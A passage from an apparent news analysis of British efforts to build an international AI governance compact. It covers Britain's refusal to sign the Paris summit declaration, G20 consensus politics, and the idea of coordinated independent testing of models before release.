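Britain's record will not make persuasion easier. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Starmer's government and the United States both declined to sign a declaration that dozens of other countries had endorsed. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. American officials could now complain that the four broad principles also lack practical clarity.

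The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could block or severely weaken a compact. But when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the remaining leaders adopted a declaration anyway. Burnham could try the same in Manchester, and the European Union, which wants global rules, would be an obvious partner.

Such an agreement could reduce the danger that worries Reynolds, that companies will withhold their newest models from a country that regulates them, though it could not make a laboratory in California comply. An American company could do without the British market for a while. But if the European Union, Japan, India and Britain all required independent tests before a model went on sale, a company that refused would lose customers in all of them at once. Burnham has not proposed this, and has so far asked the companies only to be transparent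 and work with the institute.
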